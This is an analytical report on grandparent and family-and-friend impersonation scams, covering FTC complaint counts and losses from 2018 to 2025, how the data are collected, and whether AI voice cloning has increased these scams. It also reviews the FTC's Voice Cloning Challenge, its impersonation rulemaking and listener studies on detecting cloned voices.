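# Family-and-friend impersonation scams and AI voice cloning in US fraud data

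## How do these scams work, and how does the FTC count them?

In a family-and-friend impersonation scam, someone poses as the target's relative or friend, claims to be in trouble and asks for money. The best-known form is the grandparent scam, in which the caller claims to be an older person's grandchild, or someone acting for that grandchild. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, collects reports of these frauds in a database called Consumer Sentinel and publishes yearly figures under the label "Family & Friend Imposters". Since 2023 it has also warned that criminals can use artificial intelligence to imitate a relative's voice. Any assessment of whether this technology has made the scams more common has to start with those figures and the FTC's rules for counting reports.

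### The call

The caller claims that a grandchild is in an emergency. The State of South Dakota's consumer leaflet *Grandkid Scams* describes grandchildren who need bail, are stranded, or are injured in a hospital. CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), which covers an FTC alert from November 2026, adds car repairs. The caller says that the matter is urgent and that only the target can help, then asks for secrecy, because one call to the grandchild's parents would expose the fraud. Emily Wu, an FTC attorney, describes callers who say they are "under a gag order" or don't want their parents to find out.

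A second person often then comes on the line, posing as a lawyer who needs money to represent the grandchild in court. The FTC's consumer advice page also mentions fake police officers and doctors. These figures sound official and frighten the target. The "grandchild" may also have to speak for only a few seconds before the second person takes over, and the target has no way to judge a stranger's voice.

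The scammers ask for payment in forms that are hard to reverse: a wire transfer, cryptocurrency, a payment app, or a gift card whose numbers the target reads out. In the version Wu describes, a courier comes to the door for cash, and the scammers may call again to demand more money by wire or mail.

Scammers can impersonate a grandchild without imitating the grandchild's voice. The SCARS Institute's *SCARS™ Guide* (2018), which relays an FTC warning that predates the agency's first alert about voice cloning, describes the full method. The caller sobs or claims to have broken their nose in a car accident, which explains why they sound different from the grandchild. According to the SCARS Institute, the scammer can get a name by waiting for the target to ask "Steve, is that you?" and then answering as Steve. Other details come from social media or a relative's hacked email, and the FTC notes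 that scammers sometimes guess.

These scams can also arrive by email, text or social media. The FTC warns on a bookmark of a grandchild who "calls or emails", and its advice page covers anyone who calls or sends a message claiming to be a relative or friend desperate for money. A text from an unknown number ("I've lost my phone, this is my new one") and a plea for money from a friend's hijacked social media account both belong in the FTC's category, even though neither involves a cloned voice.

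### What voice cloning changes

Voice cloning uses AI to generate speech that sounds like a particular person, based on a recording of that person. In outline, a neural network turns a short recording into numbers that describe how the speaker sounds, including pitch, timbre and some of the accent, separately from the words spoken. A second model uses those numbers to produce new speech in the same voice. Because this model has already learned how speech works from recordings of many other people, the system needs very little audio of the person it copies. The input can be typed text or another person's live speech, which the software converts into the copied voice quickly enough for a conversation.

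Moran (2026), in *The phone call that sounds exactly like your grandchild*, says that three seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice, a figure that comes from 2023 research. The FTC says only that a scammer needs a "short audio clip", perhaps from something the relative posted online. Tools have improved since 2023, so the minimum has probably not risen. But three seconds is a technical minimum, and we can't infer from it how convincing such a clone sounds to a grandmother over the phone, or how many scammers make one.

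The Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, divides a scam into four steps in *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026): the scammer contacts the victim, carries out the deception, requests payment, and moves the money. Voice cloning changes the deception step. The scammer can use a voice the target recognises instead of blaming a broken nose for sounding different, which removes one of the few warning signs in the old script. The FTC now tells people not to trust the voice at all. It advises them to hang up and call the relative on a number they know is right, or to ask something only the real person could answer.

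Voice cloning leaves the other steps much as they were. A scammer still has to find a target, learn something about the family and get the money out, and now also needs a recording of the right relative. If cloning makes a difference, it would probably appear first in the share of targets who believe the call and pay, and only later, if at all, in the number of calls.

### From a phone call to a database entry

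Suppose a 78-year-old woman hands $9,000 in cash to a courier and learns the next morning that her grandson was at work all along. She can call the FTC's helpline or fill in the form at ReportFraud.ftc.gov, and a son or daughter can file for her. The FTC (2024) estimated that a fraud report takes about five minutes online and just under nine by phone. Telephone staff ask for the same information as the web form, and she can choose how much to give. The FTC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Sentinel Network Services (SNS)* (2025) lists what the system can hold, including her contact details, whatever she knows of the scammer's name, number or address, and her own description of what happened.

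A victim's report can reach the FTC even if she never contacts the agency. The Better Business Bureau, state attorneys general, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the older people's organisation AARP, and the money-transfer firms Western Union and MoneyGram all pass complaints on to it. Many partners upload their reports in batches. In *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC told Congress that it had nearly 180 data sources, though these contribute in different ways. Microsoft, MoneyGram and Western Union sent 60,000 reports between them in 2025, while Apple, LinkedIn and Zelle post links to the FTC's own form.

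The FTC's annual *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) shows that partners supply much of Sentinel's data. Of the 6.5 million reports of every kind that Sentinel received in 2024, 41% came through the FTC's own websites and phone lines. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supplied 26% and the Better Business Bureau 17%. The FBI's IC3 supplied 195,395 reports, or 3%, so the FTC's and FBI's figures partly overlap and are not independent.

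The list of partners also changes from year to year. The FTC added 70 data sources in 2025, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). Many of the new sources deal with a single type of fraud. The autumn issue of the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) counted 44 sources for road-toll scams alone and announced a project to collect reports from courts, largely about government imposters and false jury-duty summonses. Such additions can raise the total for imposter scams even if criminals' behavior hasn't changed. They should affect the family-and-friend count much less, since few toll agencies receive reports of family-and-friend scams.

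### Categories, losses and revisions

The FTC sorts each report in Sentinel into one or more of 29 top categories. The Imposter Scams category covers cases in which someone "pretends to be a trusted person" to get money or personal information. The FTC's examples include "a friend or relative with an emergency need for money". The category has five subcategories: business imposters, family and friend imposters, government imposters, romance scams and tech support scams. They are defined by the identity the scammer claims, not by the channel or technique used.

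The woman's report belongs under Family & Friend Imposters. If the "grandson" passed her to a "police officer", it could plausibly carry the government label too, because one report may have several labels. In 2024, the five subcategory counts added up to 879,167, about 33,000 more than the 845,806 imposter reports the FTC counted. Adding subcategories together counts some reports more than once. Family & Friend Imposters accounted for 34,377 of the labels, equal to about 4% of all imposter reports.

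Sentinel records the loss as the amount the person reports losing. The Data Book describes the reports as unverified, and they are not a survey, so they don't represent the whole population. Many people who report lost nothing but recognised the scam and wanted to warn others, and the FTC counts their reports unless it states otherwise. In 2024, only 22% of imposter reports included a loss. A yearly count of family-and-friend reports therefore includes both failed and successful attempts, but only those that people chose to report.

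Her $9,000 goes into the loss total. If she had lost $1 million or more, the FTC would still have counted her report but not the money, because its loss calculations include only amounts from $1 to $999,999. The Data Book gives no reason for the ceiling. Presumably it keeps a mistyped figure or one enormous case from distorting a small subcategory, but it also understates the total whenever a reported loss of $1 million or more is real.

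Many fraud reports are incomplete, which limits how finely the data can be broken down. In 2024, 58% of all fraud reports included how the scammer made contact, and 45% included a usable age. Only 18% included a payment method, partly because most reports involved no loss. The FTC calculates its percentages from the reports that contain the relevant answer, so its figures on victims' ages are based on fewer than half of the reports.

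The totals for past years also change. The FTC assigns each report to the year the person filed it, but some partners send their reports after the year has ended, and new partners often add reports from earlier years. Two editions of the Data Book can therefore give different figures for the same year, and the online version at ftc.gov/exploredata may differ from both. Twice a year, the FTC deletes reports more than five years old unless a law enforcement agency has asked it to keep them for a case.

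### No published category for AI

The Data Book's detailed list has subcategories as narrow as prepaid phone cards and timeshare resales, but none for voice cloning, deepfakes or artificial intelligence of any kind. The FTC updated its categories in October 2024, according to the spring issue of its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025). That was more than a year after its first warning about cloned voices, but the subcategories in the March 2025 Data Book still include no AI entry.

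The documents that describe the reporting form also suggest, though less certainly, that it has no question about AI. The privacy assessment, which the FTC reviewed in February 2025, lists the information that the system may hold and includes no AI field. It mentions "voiceprint" only as an example of a biometric identifier in a generic checklist of personal data, unrelated to how a scammer produced a voice. The 2024 filing on the forms mentions no AI question either. Neither document reproduces the form screen by screen, so the live site could still include one. Even if it does, the Data Book has no category for the answers.

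The remaining place to look for signs of cloning is the report's free-form description. If the woman writes that the caller had her grandson's exact voice, an investigator with access to Sentinel can find her words with a keyword search, but the public can't because the database is open only to law enforcement. Her words would still be weak evidence of cloning. People mistook sobbing strangers for their grandchildren before these tools existed, and she has no way to tell a good clone from a good actor. An increase in reports that mention AI could reflect more cloning or greater public awareness of it.

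## What do the FTC's reports and losses show?

Reports of family-and-friend impersonation scams rose by 80% between 2019 and 2021, from 20,137 to 36,264, then stayed between 33,759 and 37,340 a year through 2024. Losses are much harder to track because the FTC seldom publishes a separate total for this subcategory.

### Reports by year

Each Data Book has an appendix with three years of counts for every subcategory. In the table below, the 2018 and 2019 figures come from the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2020*, the 2020 figures from the 2022 edition, the 2021 figures from the 2023 edition (published in 2024), and the 2022 to 2024 figures from the 2024 edition.

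| Year | Family-and-friend reports | All imposter reports | Family-and-friend share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21,655 | 549,922 | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 20,137 | 645,874 | 3.1% |
| 2020 | 25,446 | 503,153 | 5.1% |
| 2021 | 36,264 | 995,480 | 3.6% |
| 2022 | 37,340 | 761,775 | 4.9% |
| 2023 | 33,759 | 856,248 | 3.9% |
| 2024 | 34,377 | 845,806 | 4.1% |
| 2025 | No figure found | More than 1 million | Unknown |
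| 2026 | No figure found | No figure found | Unknown |

Nearly all the growth in reports came in 2020 and 2021, when they rose by 26% and 43%. Reports rose by only 3% in 2022, the peak year, then fell by 10% in 2023 and rose by 2% in 2024. The 2024 total was about 8%, or 2,963 reports, below the peak.

Some of these changes are no larger than the FTC's revisions to its counts. The agency first put the 2022 count at 36,393, raised it to 37,371 a year later and then lowered it slightly to 37,340. The net addition of 947 reports is larger than the increase between 2023 and 2024. The 2024 figure is a first count and may also rise as late reports arrive. Using the first published count for every year reduces the fall from 2022 to 2024 from 8% to between 5% and 6%. It is therefore safer to describe reports over these years as roughly flat than as falling.

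The comparison with 2018 and 2019 is less reliable because the FTC was collecting reports from fewer sources then. When it announced the 2020 figures, the FTC welcomed the FBI's IC3 and state consumer agencies in Florida and Connecticut as new contributors, so it may have picked up some scams in 2020 that it would have missed a year earlier. But the larger increase came in 2021, after all three had joined.

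The FTC has released 2025 figures for imposter scams as a whole and for some of the larger subcategories. Neither its May 2026 consumer alert nor its June 2026 press release gives a count for family-and-friend scams. The most likely place to find a newer figure is the agency's online dashboard, which it updates every quarter.

### Compared with other imposter scams

Family and friend imposters were the smallest of the five imposter subcategories in every year from 2018 to 2024. The Atlanta Fed's *Curtailing Authorized Push Payment Fraud Means Curtailing Phone Scammers* (2024) remarks that people hear a lot about grandparent and romance scams even though they are less common than others. In 2024 the FTC received about 13 reports of business imposters for each report of a family or friend imposter.

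Imposter scam reports rose by 11% overall between 2022 and 2024, but the trend varied by subcategory. Government-imposter reports rose by 35%, from 197,496 to 265,975, and business-imposter reports rose by 13%, from 399,753 to 450,104. Family-and-friend reports fell by 8%, a smaller decline than those in romance scam reports (15%) and tech support reports (23%).

The trend in government-imposter reports depends heavily on the starting year. The FTC recorded 396,551 of these reports in 2021, about twice as many as in 2022. From 2021 to 2024, government-imposter reports fell by a third, business-imposter reports rose by 13%, and family-and-friend reports fell by 5%. The family-and-friend count was the steadiest of the five over those four years, with a difference of fewer than 3,600 reports between its highest and lowest values.

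In the Data Book, family and friend imposters' share of reports fell from 0.70% in 2022 to 0.53% in 2024, mostly because other categories grew. These percentages are based on everything in Sentinel, including identity theft and complaints about banks. Complaints about credit bureaus and the companies that supply them with information more than doubled over the same period, to 1.35 million, which reduced every other category's share.

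### What people lost

The most detailed loss figures come from the FTC's second Consumer Protection Data Spotlight, a 2018 analysis of complaints to the agency about family-and-friend scams. People reported losing $41 million to these scams in 12 months, up 58% from $26 million the year before. Reported losses rose in all age groups. The median loss was $2,000, and in about half of the complaints the scammer claimed to be in jail or other legal trouble.

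The FTC was most concerned about cash. One in four people aged 70 and over said they had mailed cash to the scammer, up from one in fourteen the year before. People in this age group who mailed cash had a median loss of $9,000, but they are too narrow a group to represent older victims in general.

People lost $492 million to imposter scams of all kinds in 2018, according to FTC data in Kiplinger's *Scams Cost Consumers $8.8 Billion in 2022*. The $41 million would be about 8% of that, although family-and-friend scams made up only about 4% of imposter reports. The comparison is rough because the FTC's 12 months may not match the calendar year, but it suggests that family-and-friend reports then involved more money on average than other imposter reports.

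Full annual loss totals and median losses for family-and-friend scams are missing for every year from 2019 to 2025. The Data Book's detailed appendix gives report counts without losses, and its loss tables cover only broader categories such as Imposter Scams. The FTC evidently has the data to calculate the missing figures, since it has published losses for other subcategories. For example, in its release on the 2024 data, the FTC reported that losses to job and employment agency scams had grown from $90 million in 2020 to $501 million in 2024.

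The next table shows the few family-and-friend figures alongside total imposter losses. The totals for 2018 to 2022 come from Kiplinger and closely match the $2.4 billion for 2021 and $2.6 billion for 2022 in an FTC press release. Later totals come from the Data Books and the FTC's 2026 announcements.

| Year | Losses to all imposter scams | Losses to family-and-friend scams |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $492 million | $41 million (12-month period in the 2018 analysis) |
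| 2019 | $900 million | No figure found |
| 2020 | $1.23 billion | No figure found |
| 2021 | $2.40 billion | No figure found |
| 2022 | $2.67 billion | About $11 million (phone reports only) |
| 2023 | $2.67 billion | No figure found |
| 2024 | $2.95 billion | No figure found |
| 2025 | $3.5 billion | No figure found |

In 2019, total losses to imposter scams rose by 83% while reports of family-and-friend impersonation fell by 7%. Between 2022 and 2024, the losses rose by 11% and the reports fell by 8%. Family-and-friend losses could still have grown despite fewer reports, if a larger share of targets paid or if each victim paid more. This can't be checked from the published tables, which lack annual loss figures for the subcategory.

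Subtraction gives a very rough idea of the scale in 2025. In its June release, the FTC (2026) put losses at nearly $1 billion for business imposters and about $920 million for government imposters. That leaves around $1.6 billion for the other three subcategories. In its consumer alert, the FTC (2026) reported that romance scam losses rose by 22% to "$1.48 million". This is almost certainly a misprint for billion, because the alert also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, and $1.48 million would cover only about 730 losses of that size.

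If romance scams took $1.48 billion, about $100 million remains for tech support and family-and-friend scams combined. Rounding in the other figures could shift that amount by tens of millions of dollars, and the remainder would be too low if the FTC counted some losses in two categories. Even so, people probably reported losing far less to family-and-friend scams than to scammers posing as banks, officials or romantic partners.

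### The 5,100 phone cases

A partial loss figure for 2022, $11 million across about 5,100 cases, has circulated widely. It seems to come from Pranshu Verma's Washington Post article *They thought loved ones were calling for help. It was an AI scam*, which Synovus' *AI Voice Fraud on the Rise* dates to March 5, 2023. According to Android Authority, a technology site, the Post reported over 36,000 imposter cases in 2022. More than 5,000 of them took place by phone and cost victims $11 million, according to FTC officials.

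The officials' larger number matches the FTC's family-and-friend category, which had 36,393 reports for 2022 in the Data Book published in early 2023, compared with 725,989 imposter reports of all kinds. The 5,100 are therefore family-and-friend reports that list a phone call as the contact method, about 14% of the subcategory. Some of the remaining 86% probably also involved phone calls, because many people leave the contact method out of their reports.

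Other outlets soon dropped the qualification. PC Gamer's *AI is being used to 'supercharge' phone scams with the cloned voices* gives the 5,100 as the number of "phone scams" in 2022. That figure is far too low for all phone scams. According to the Atlanta Fed, about 300,000 of the fraud reports the FTC received in 2023 involved a phone call, nearly 60 times as many. Phone scams also include fake tax officials, fake bank staff and many other callers who have nothing to do with the target's family.

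A second misreading is that the figure measures AI fraud. The 5,100 reports include any in which someone impersonated a relative or friend and made contact by phone, whether or not they used AI. Yet The Conversation's *Voice deepfakes are calling* attributes the $11 million to "simulated voices", and Ars Technica's *Thousands scammed by AI voices mimicking loved ones in emergencies* (2023) makes the same claim in its headline. The Post's headline had already linked the story to AI, and the article described individual cases, such as an older couple who sent more than $15,000. Readers could easily assume that the FTC's total counted people in the same position.

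The $11 million for 2022 covers only family-and-friend scams reported as phone calls. It isn't a total for the year because it leaves out losses from reports that give another contact method or none. Comparing it with the $41 million from 2018, which covers all contact methods, would wrongly suggest that losses fell sharply.

### Why the imposter totals don't measure voice cloning

The loss totals of $2.95 billion for 2024 and $3.5 billion for 2025 are broader still because they combine five kinds of impersonation. The FTC's description of the 2025 losses focuses on fake companies and agencies. Among business imposters, those posing as banks accounted for the highest losses. Some of the costliest scams began with a fake security alert, often one that appeared to come from a bank, that led victims to move money to "protect" it. A scammer can do this with a text message and a stranger's voice,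 so it doesn't require voice cloning.

A small number of large losses can also move the total. The median reported loss was $800 in 2024. Quartz (2026) puts it at $700 for 2025 and reports that roughly four in five people lost nothing. The median fell even though the total rose by nearly a fifth. Lois Greisman, an associate director at the FTC, told Congress in March 2026 that the growth in fraud losses of all kinds was partly due to a sharp rise in reports of losses of $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

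Imposter reports passed 1 million in 2025, and again much of the growth was outside the family-and-friend subcategory. Government-imposter reports rose by 40%, which the FTC attributes partly to bogus messages about unpaid road tolls. A 40% rise from the 2024 count is about 106,000 additional reports, three times the size of the entire family-and-friend subcategory, so the total could have grown by that much without any increase in family-and-friend reports. Some of the rise may also reflect the FTC's new data sources. By spring 2026 it had received thousands of government-imposter reports from federal, state and county courts, according to its newsletter for Sentinel users.

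The family-and-friend subcategory can't serve as a count of voice-cloning scams either, because it includes scams that involve no cloning and would miss cloning scams that fall under other subcategories. For example, if a scammer cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive an employee, a report of that call would more naturally fall under business imposters.

The totals also do not set an upper limit on losses from voice cloning, because many victims never report. According to The Spokesman-Review, the FTC has estimated that fraud of all kinds may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, nearly 16 times the $12.5 billion they reported. The rate of underreporting may be quite different for grandparents who have handed cash to a courier, so multiplying their reported losses by 16 would not give a usable estimate.

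Some published claims about voice cloning are inconsistent with the FTC's reported totals. Fox 4's *AI voice scams surge 241% post-pandemic, Americans lost more than $12 billion* puts losses to AI voice scams at more than $12.5 billion in 2023. That year, people reported losing $10.0 billion to all the kinds of fraud the FTC tracks combined, including $4.6 billion to investment scams.

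## What has the FTC done about voice cloning?

On March 20, 2023, the FTC (2023) published a consumer alert saying that a scammer "could" clone a grandson's voice and call, sounding exactly like him, to say he had wrecked the car and was in jail. The alert described no actual case and gave no count of people who had received such a call.

The FTC advised people to call the relative back on a known number and, if the relative doesn't answer, to try other family members or friends. This works equally well against a cloned voice and a sobbing impersonator, because the target doesn't have to judge whether the voice is real.

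According to NPR (2023), an FTC spokesperson said the agency couldn't estimate how many people had reported losing money to voice-cloning scammers. NPR kept the FTC's tentative wording ("could") and described individual cases instead. Scammers had posed as the boss of a UK energy firm's chief executive and demanded $243,000, a cloned voice had fooled a bank manager in Hong Kong, and at least eight older people in Canada had lost a combined $200,000 in an apparent cloning scam. All three cases occurred outside the United States, and only the Canadian one resembled a grandparent scam. Other outlets were less careful, for example in their use of the $11 million figure for 2022.

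Several readers commented under the alert that a caller had sounded just like their grandchild. One described a voicemail from a friend supposedly jailed in Mexico. The voice sounded authentic except for a metallic echo, and it used swear words the friend never used. These accounts suggest voice cloning, but nobody tested the audio.

The FTC's wording soon became firmer. In its *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), sent that July to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, the agency wrote that scammers "already are using voice cloning technology to turbocharge fraud". It expected the problem to grow as the tools spread, but still gave no number of cases.

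### The Voice Cloning Challenge

The FTC announced a public contest, the Voice Cloning Challenge, on November 16, 2023, and accepted entries from January 2 to 12, 2024. Entrants could propose a product, a policy or a procedure, but it had to help at one or more of three points:

- **Prevention or authentication:** limiting unauthorised use of voice-cloning software.
- **Real-time detection or monitoring:** spotting a cloned voice while someone is using it.
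- **Post-use evaluation:** checking afterwards whether a recording contains a cloned voice.

Checking the audio afterward could expose a fake family emergency voicemail before the target responds, but after a live call it would mainly help investigators, and only if someone had recorded the conversation.

FTC staff chose up to 20 finalists from one-page summaries and optional videos. Three outside judges then read the finalists' explanations, which could be up to ten pages long. The judges were Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton; Britt Paris, an information scholar at Rutgers; and Beau Woods, who runs a security firm. Half of the 100 points were for how well an idea worked and how feasible it was to deploy, including whether it required changes to phone networks. Another 30 were for how well it would keep working as cloning improves, and 20 were for placing responsibility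 on companies instead of consumers.

Entrants could submit ideas they had not yet built. The judges did not test the entries under real-world conditions, according to NPR's *The government announced winners of a contest* (2024), so a prize is not evidence that a tool works on actual scam calls.

The FTC originally planned unequal prizes. Popular Science's *The FTC wants your help fighting AI vocal cloning scams* (2024) listed $25,000 for the winner, $4,000 for a runner-up and $2,000 each for up to three honourable mentions, a total of up to $35,000. On April 8, 2024, the agency instead announced four equal winners. Three split the $35,000, receiving about $11,667 each. The fourth, Pindrop Security, received recognition but no money because the FTC's rules barred organisations with ten or more employees from the cash prizes.

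### How the winning ideas would work on a family call

AI Detect, from the small company OmniSpeech, classifies speech as real or synthetic. Its chief executive, David Przygoda, told NPR that the software extracts features such as inflection and learns how they differ between genuine and fake audio. He said synthetic voices have trouble moving from one emotion to another. That clue may be missing from a family emergency call, because the "grandson" is distraught throughout and may speak for only a few seconds.

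False alarms are another problem. OmniSpeech said in its contest video that the tool should be more than 99.9% accurate. Suppose it were exactly 99.9% accurate on both real and cloned voices, and that one call in 100,000 used a clone (a rate chosen for illustration). In a million calls, it would catch nearly all of the ten clones but wrongly flag about 1,000 genuine callers. People who had received several false warnings might well ignore a correct one.

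Pindrop's system also looks for signs of synthetic speech. According to the FTC's announcement of the winners, it evaluates an incoming call or other digital audio in two-second chunks and flags those that may be fake. This could warn the person during the call, when a warning would be most useful. But if the cloned "grandson" speaks for four seconds and then hands over to a human posing as his lawyer, only about two chunks contain synthetic speech for the system to detect.

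DeFake would act earlier, before a scammer has made the clone. Ning Zhang, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed protecting voice recordings with small distortions that people can't hear but that mislead cloning software. The resulting clone should sound like someone else, according to WashU. But every recording a scammer could use needs this protection. If the grandson has protected his new videos but left an old, unprotected one online, or a friend has posted an unprotected clip of him, the scammer can use that instead.

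OriginStory, proposed by Visar Berisha of Arizona State University and his colleagues, is meant to prove that speech came from a person. A recording device would use sensors to measure signals from the speaker's throat and mouth while it records the sound, then watermark the audio as human speech. NPR reported that newer iPhones and Android phones lacked the sensors it needs. Until most phones have them, a call without the watermark could come from a scammer or from a real grandson with an ordinary phone.

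OriginStory could correctly authenticate a call as human speech even if the caller were a stranger pretending to be the grandson, as long as he used a suitable phone. The two detectors would also miss him because his voice is real, and DeFake does nothing about a scammer who doesn't need a recording. Even if all four ideas worked perfectly, scammers could still impersonate family and friends without voice cloning.

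The FTC did not present any of these approaches as a complete answer. In *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024), the FTC's technology staff noted that fraudsters may remove or alter watermarks and that studies had found detectors vary widely in effectiveness. They also saw promise in detection software that runs directly on a phone and could warn people during a call.

Berisha was more pessimistic about detection. He told NPR that AI-based detectors would work less well each year and eventually "stop working altogether". He was promoting an alternative, but NPR also reported that developers must keep training detectors on new voice generators and that poor sound quality can make existing tools less reliable. Phone calls often have poor sound quality.

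The three cash winners' projects were still at an early stage in 2024. Przygoda said that AI Detect wasn't ready for independent testing, Zhang called his project a first step, and Berisha's team was concentrating on hardware that already had suitable sensors. Pindrop described its award as validation of a decade of work on voice clones and other deepfakes. The FTC said in its July comment that it hoped the winners would reach the market, as some winners of its earlier robocall contests had. These accounts all date from 2024, so they don't show whether any of the four projects protects ordinary family calls in 2026.

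### The Impersonation Rule

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), usually called the Impersonation Rule, took effect on April 1, 2024. It prohibits posing as a government body, a business, or an official or agent of either. The FTC began work on it in December 2021, 15 months before the voice-cloning alert, so the rule did not originate as a response to scams that clone a relative's voice.

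This kind of impersonation was already illegal under the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. The new rule lets the FTC seek money for victims and civil penalties from violators in federal court.

The FTC's rule against impersonating governments and businesses covers some of the people on a typical grandparent-scam call, but not the one posing as the grandchild. The FTC gives the example of a caller who falsely claims to be "from the Clerk's Office", which implies a connection with a court. A fake police officer who demands bail would presumably break the rule in the same way. A caller who says only "Grandma, it's me" is not posing as a government or business, however convincing the voice.

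By June 2026 the FTC had brought a dozen enforcement actions under the rule and obtained more than $70 million for consumers. The cases it listed for 2025 and 2026 involved tax help, health insurance, debt relief and money-making schemes, and none involved a family emergency scam.

### The proposal to cover individuals

When the FTC published the final rule on March 1, 2024, it also proposed extending the rule to prohibit the impersonation of individuals and changing its title to match. In announcing the proposal, the FTC cited the threat from AI-generated deepfakes. The wider ban would cover grandparent scams and romance scams, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI*.

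As with governments and businesses, the extension would mainly change what the FTC could do after catching someone. The agency said that the FTC Act already prohibited deceptive impersonation of individuals, so a scammer who cloned a grandson's voice was breaking the law even without the amendment.

A second, much more contentious part of the proposal would have made companies liable for providing goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, someone would use for unlawful impersonation. A voice-cloning company could have been liable as well as the person making the call. Technology groups objected that companies might have to spend heavily to police how customers used their products, and that the threat of liability would discourage useful tools. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Software & Information Industry Association opposed this part but supported the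 ban on impersonating individuals.

The FTC set aside the question of company liability "at this time" in a December 26 notice in the Federal Register (2024). It kept the proposed ban on impersonating individuals and scheduled an online hearing for January 17, 2025, at which nine commenters could speak. The agency saw no need for cross-examination because all the factual disputes that commenters had raised concerned company liability.

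The FTC doesn't appear to have adopted or formally withdrawn its 2024 proposal to extend the impersonation rule to individuals. On September 24, 2026, the FTC (2026) announced that it was considering a different update, about the role of platforms in promoting impersonation scams. The announcement still called the rule "Impersonation of Government and Businesses", the title that the 2024 proposal would have changed, which is good evidence that the extension has not taken effect.

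The newer proposal focuses on online advertising. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the FTC's complaint that search engines, social media and marketplaces profit from optimising ads whether or not the advertisers are legitimate.

TechFreedom, a technology policy group, opposes the plan. Its *FTC’s Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* (2026) argues that federal law protects websites when they recommend other people's content, and that the FTC wrongly limits this protection to passive hosting. Whoever is right, tougher duties for advertising platforms would probably do more to stop scammers who pose as companies than those who pose as relatives, because a scammer posing as a grandson can telephone a grandmother without advertising.

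### The 2026 campaign

The FTC's 2026 campaign on imposter scams, called Never Ever, also leaves out scammers who pose as relatives. It ran from June 15 to 26, around World Elder Abuse Awareness Day, with partners including the Department of Justice, the American Bankers Association, Google and Microsoft. The campaign tells people what governments and businesses will "never ever" do. The FTC didn't mention family impersonation or cloned voices in its announcement.

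The format would be difficult to extend to families because a bank can promise never to tell customers to move their savings to "protect" them, but grandchildren sometimes do have car accidents and ask for money. Advice for families has to focus on checking who is calling, a subject the FTC returned to in a separate November 2026 alert about grandchild emergencies.

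## Has AI voice cloning increased these scams?

Listening experiments show that cloned voices can deceive people, and some criminals have used them, but this doesn't establish that cloning has increased the number of family-and-friend scams or the amount people lose to them. To establish that, researchers would need either counts of cloned-voice scam calls over several years, which neither the FTC nor the FBI has published, or a jump in total scams or losses that nothing else explains.

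### How easily a clone deceives listeners

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month, and tested the clones on 604 listeners. About half of the listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. They rarely confused two different people with similar voices. Like people who receive scam calls, these listeners had not been warned that a voice might be artificial.

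The other 300 listeners had to say whether each clip was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even though they were listening for fakes, they mistook about four in ten clones for real voices.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result from 50 British listeners, who labelled 58% of clones and 62% of genuine recordings as human, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had removed breaths and stutters from all the clips, which may have made the real voices sound less human than usual.

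These listeners were judging strangers, whereas a grandmother knows her grandson's voice. The evidence on whether familiarity helps is mixed. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of their own voice and a friend's. They found the clones less trustworthy than real recordings, or about the same, while people who didn't know the speakers tended to rate the clones higher. Familiarity apparently makes people more sensitive to flaws in a copy, though nobody asked them to pick out the fakes. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier studies, including one in which participants correctly recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases.

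Gohsen and colleagues also tested whether distraction affects accuracy. Their 30 participants judged newsreaders' voices with 68% accuracy when they only listened and 66% when they also had to watch for a sequence of numbers. Watching for numbers is far less distracting than hearing that a grandson is in jail, and the oldest participant was 36.

Scam wording may make AI voices harder to detect. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to 16 short clips about bank fraud, taxes and prizes, and correctly classified only 37.5% as AI or human. The AI clips used two stock voices, not copies of real people, so this small experiment is weak evidence of how well people would recognise a relative.

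Practice doesn't seem to help people detect deepfake speech much. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, gave 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of labelled examples and found minimal improvement. This supports the FTC's advice to hang up and call back rather than try to judge the voice. But none of these experiments tested whether a relative's cloned voice on the phone would persuade someone to send money.

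### Proving that a scammer used a clone

The best evidence of cloning comes from finding the person who made the audio. In January 2024, thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues name the man who made the recording with ElevenLabs for $150. They also name the political consultant behind the calls, who was fined $6 million. The voice was therefore a confirmed clone, but the calls were meant to suppress votes, not to steal from families.

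ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes a more recent case, with an alleged theft of about $129 million. The alleged methods included deepfakes and voice cloning, according to Miller (2026), in *3 accused of using AI to impersonate CEOs in $129M fraud scheme*. An indictment is only an accusation, so this case is weaker evidence than one in which the maker of the fake was identified. It also concerns corporate impersonation, not a family scam.

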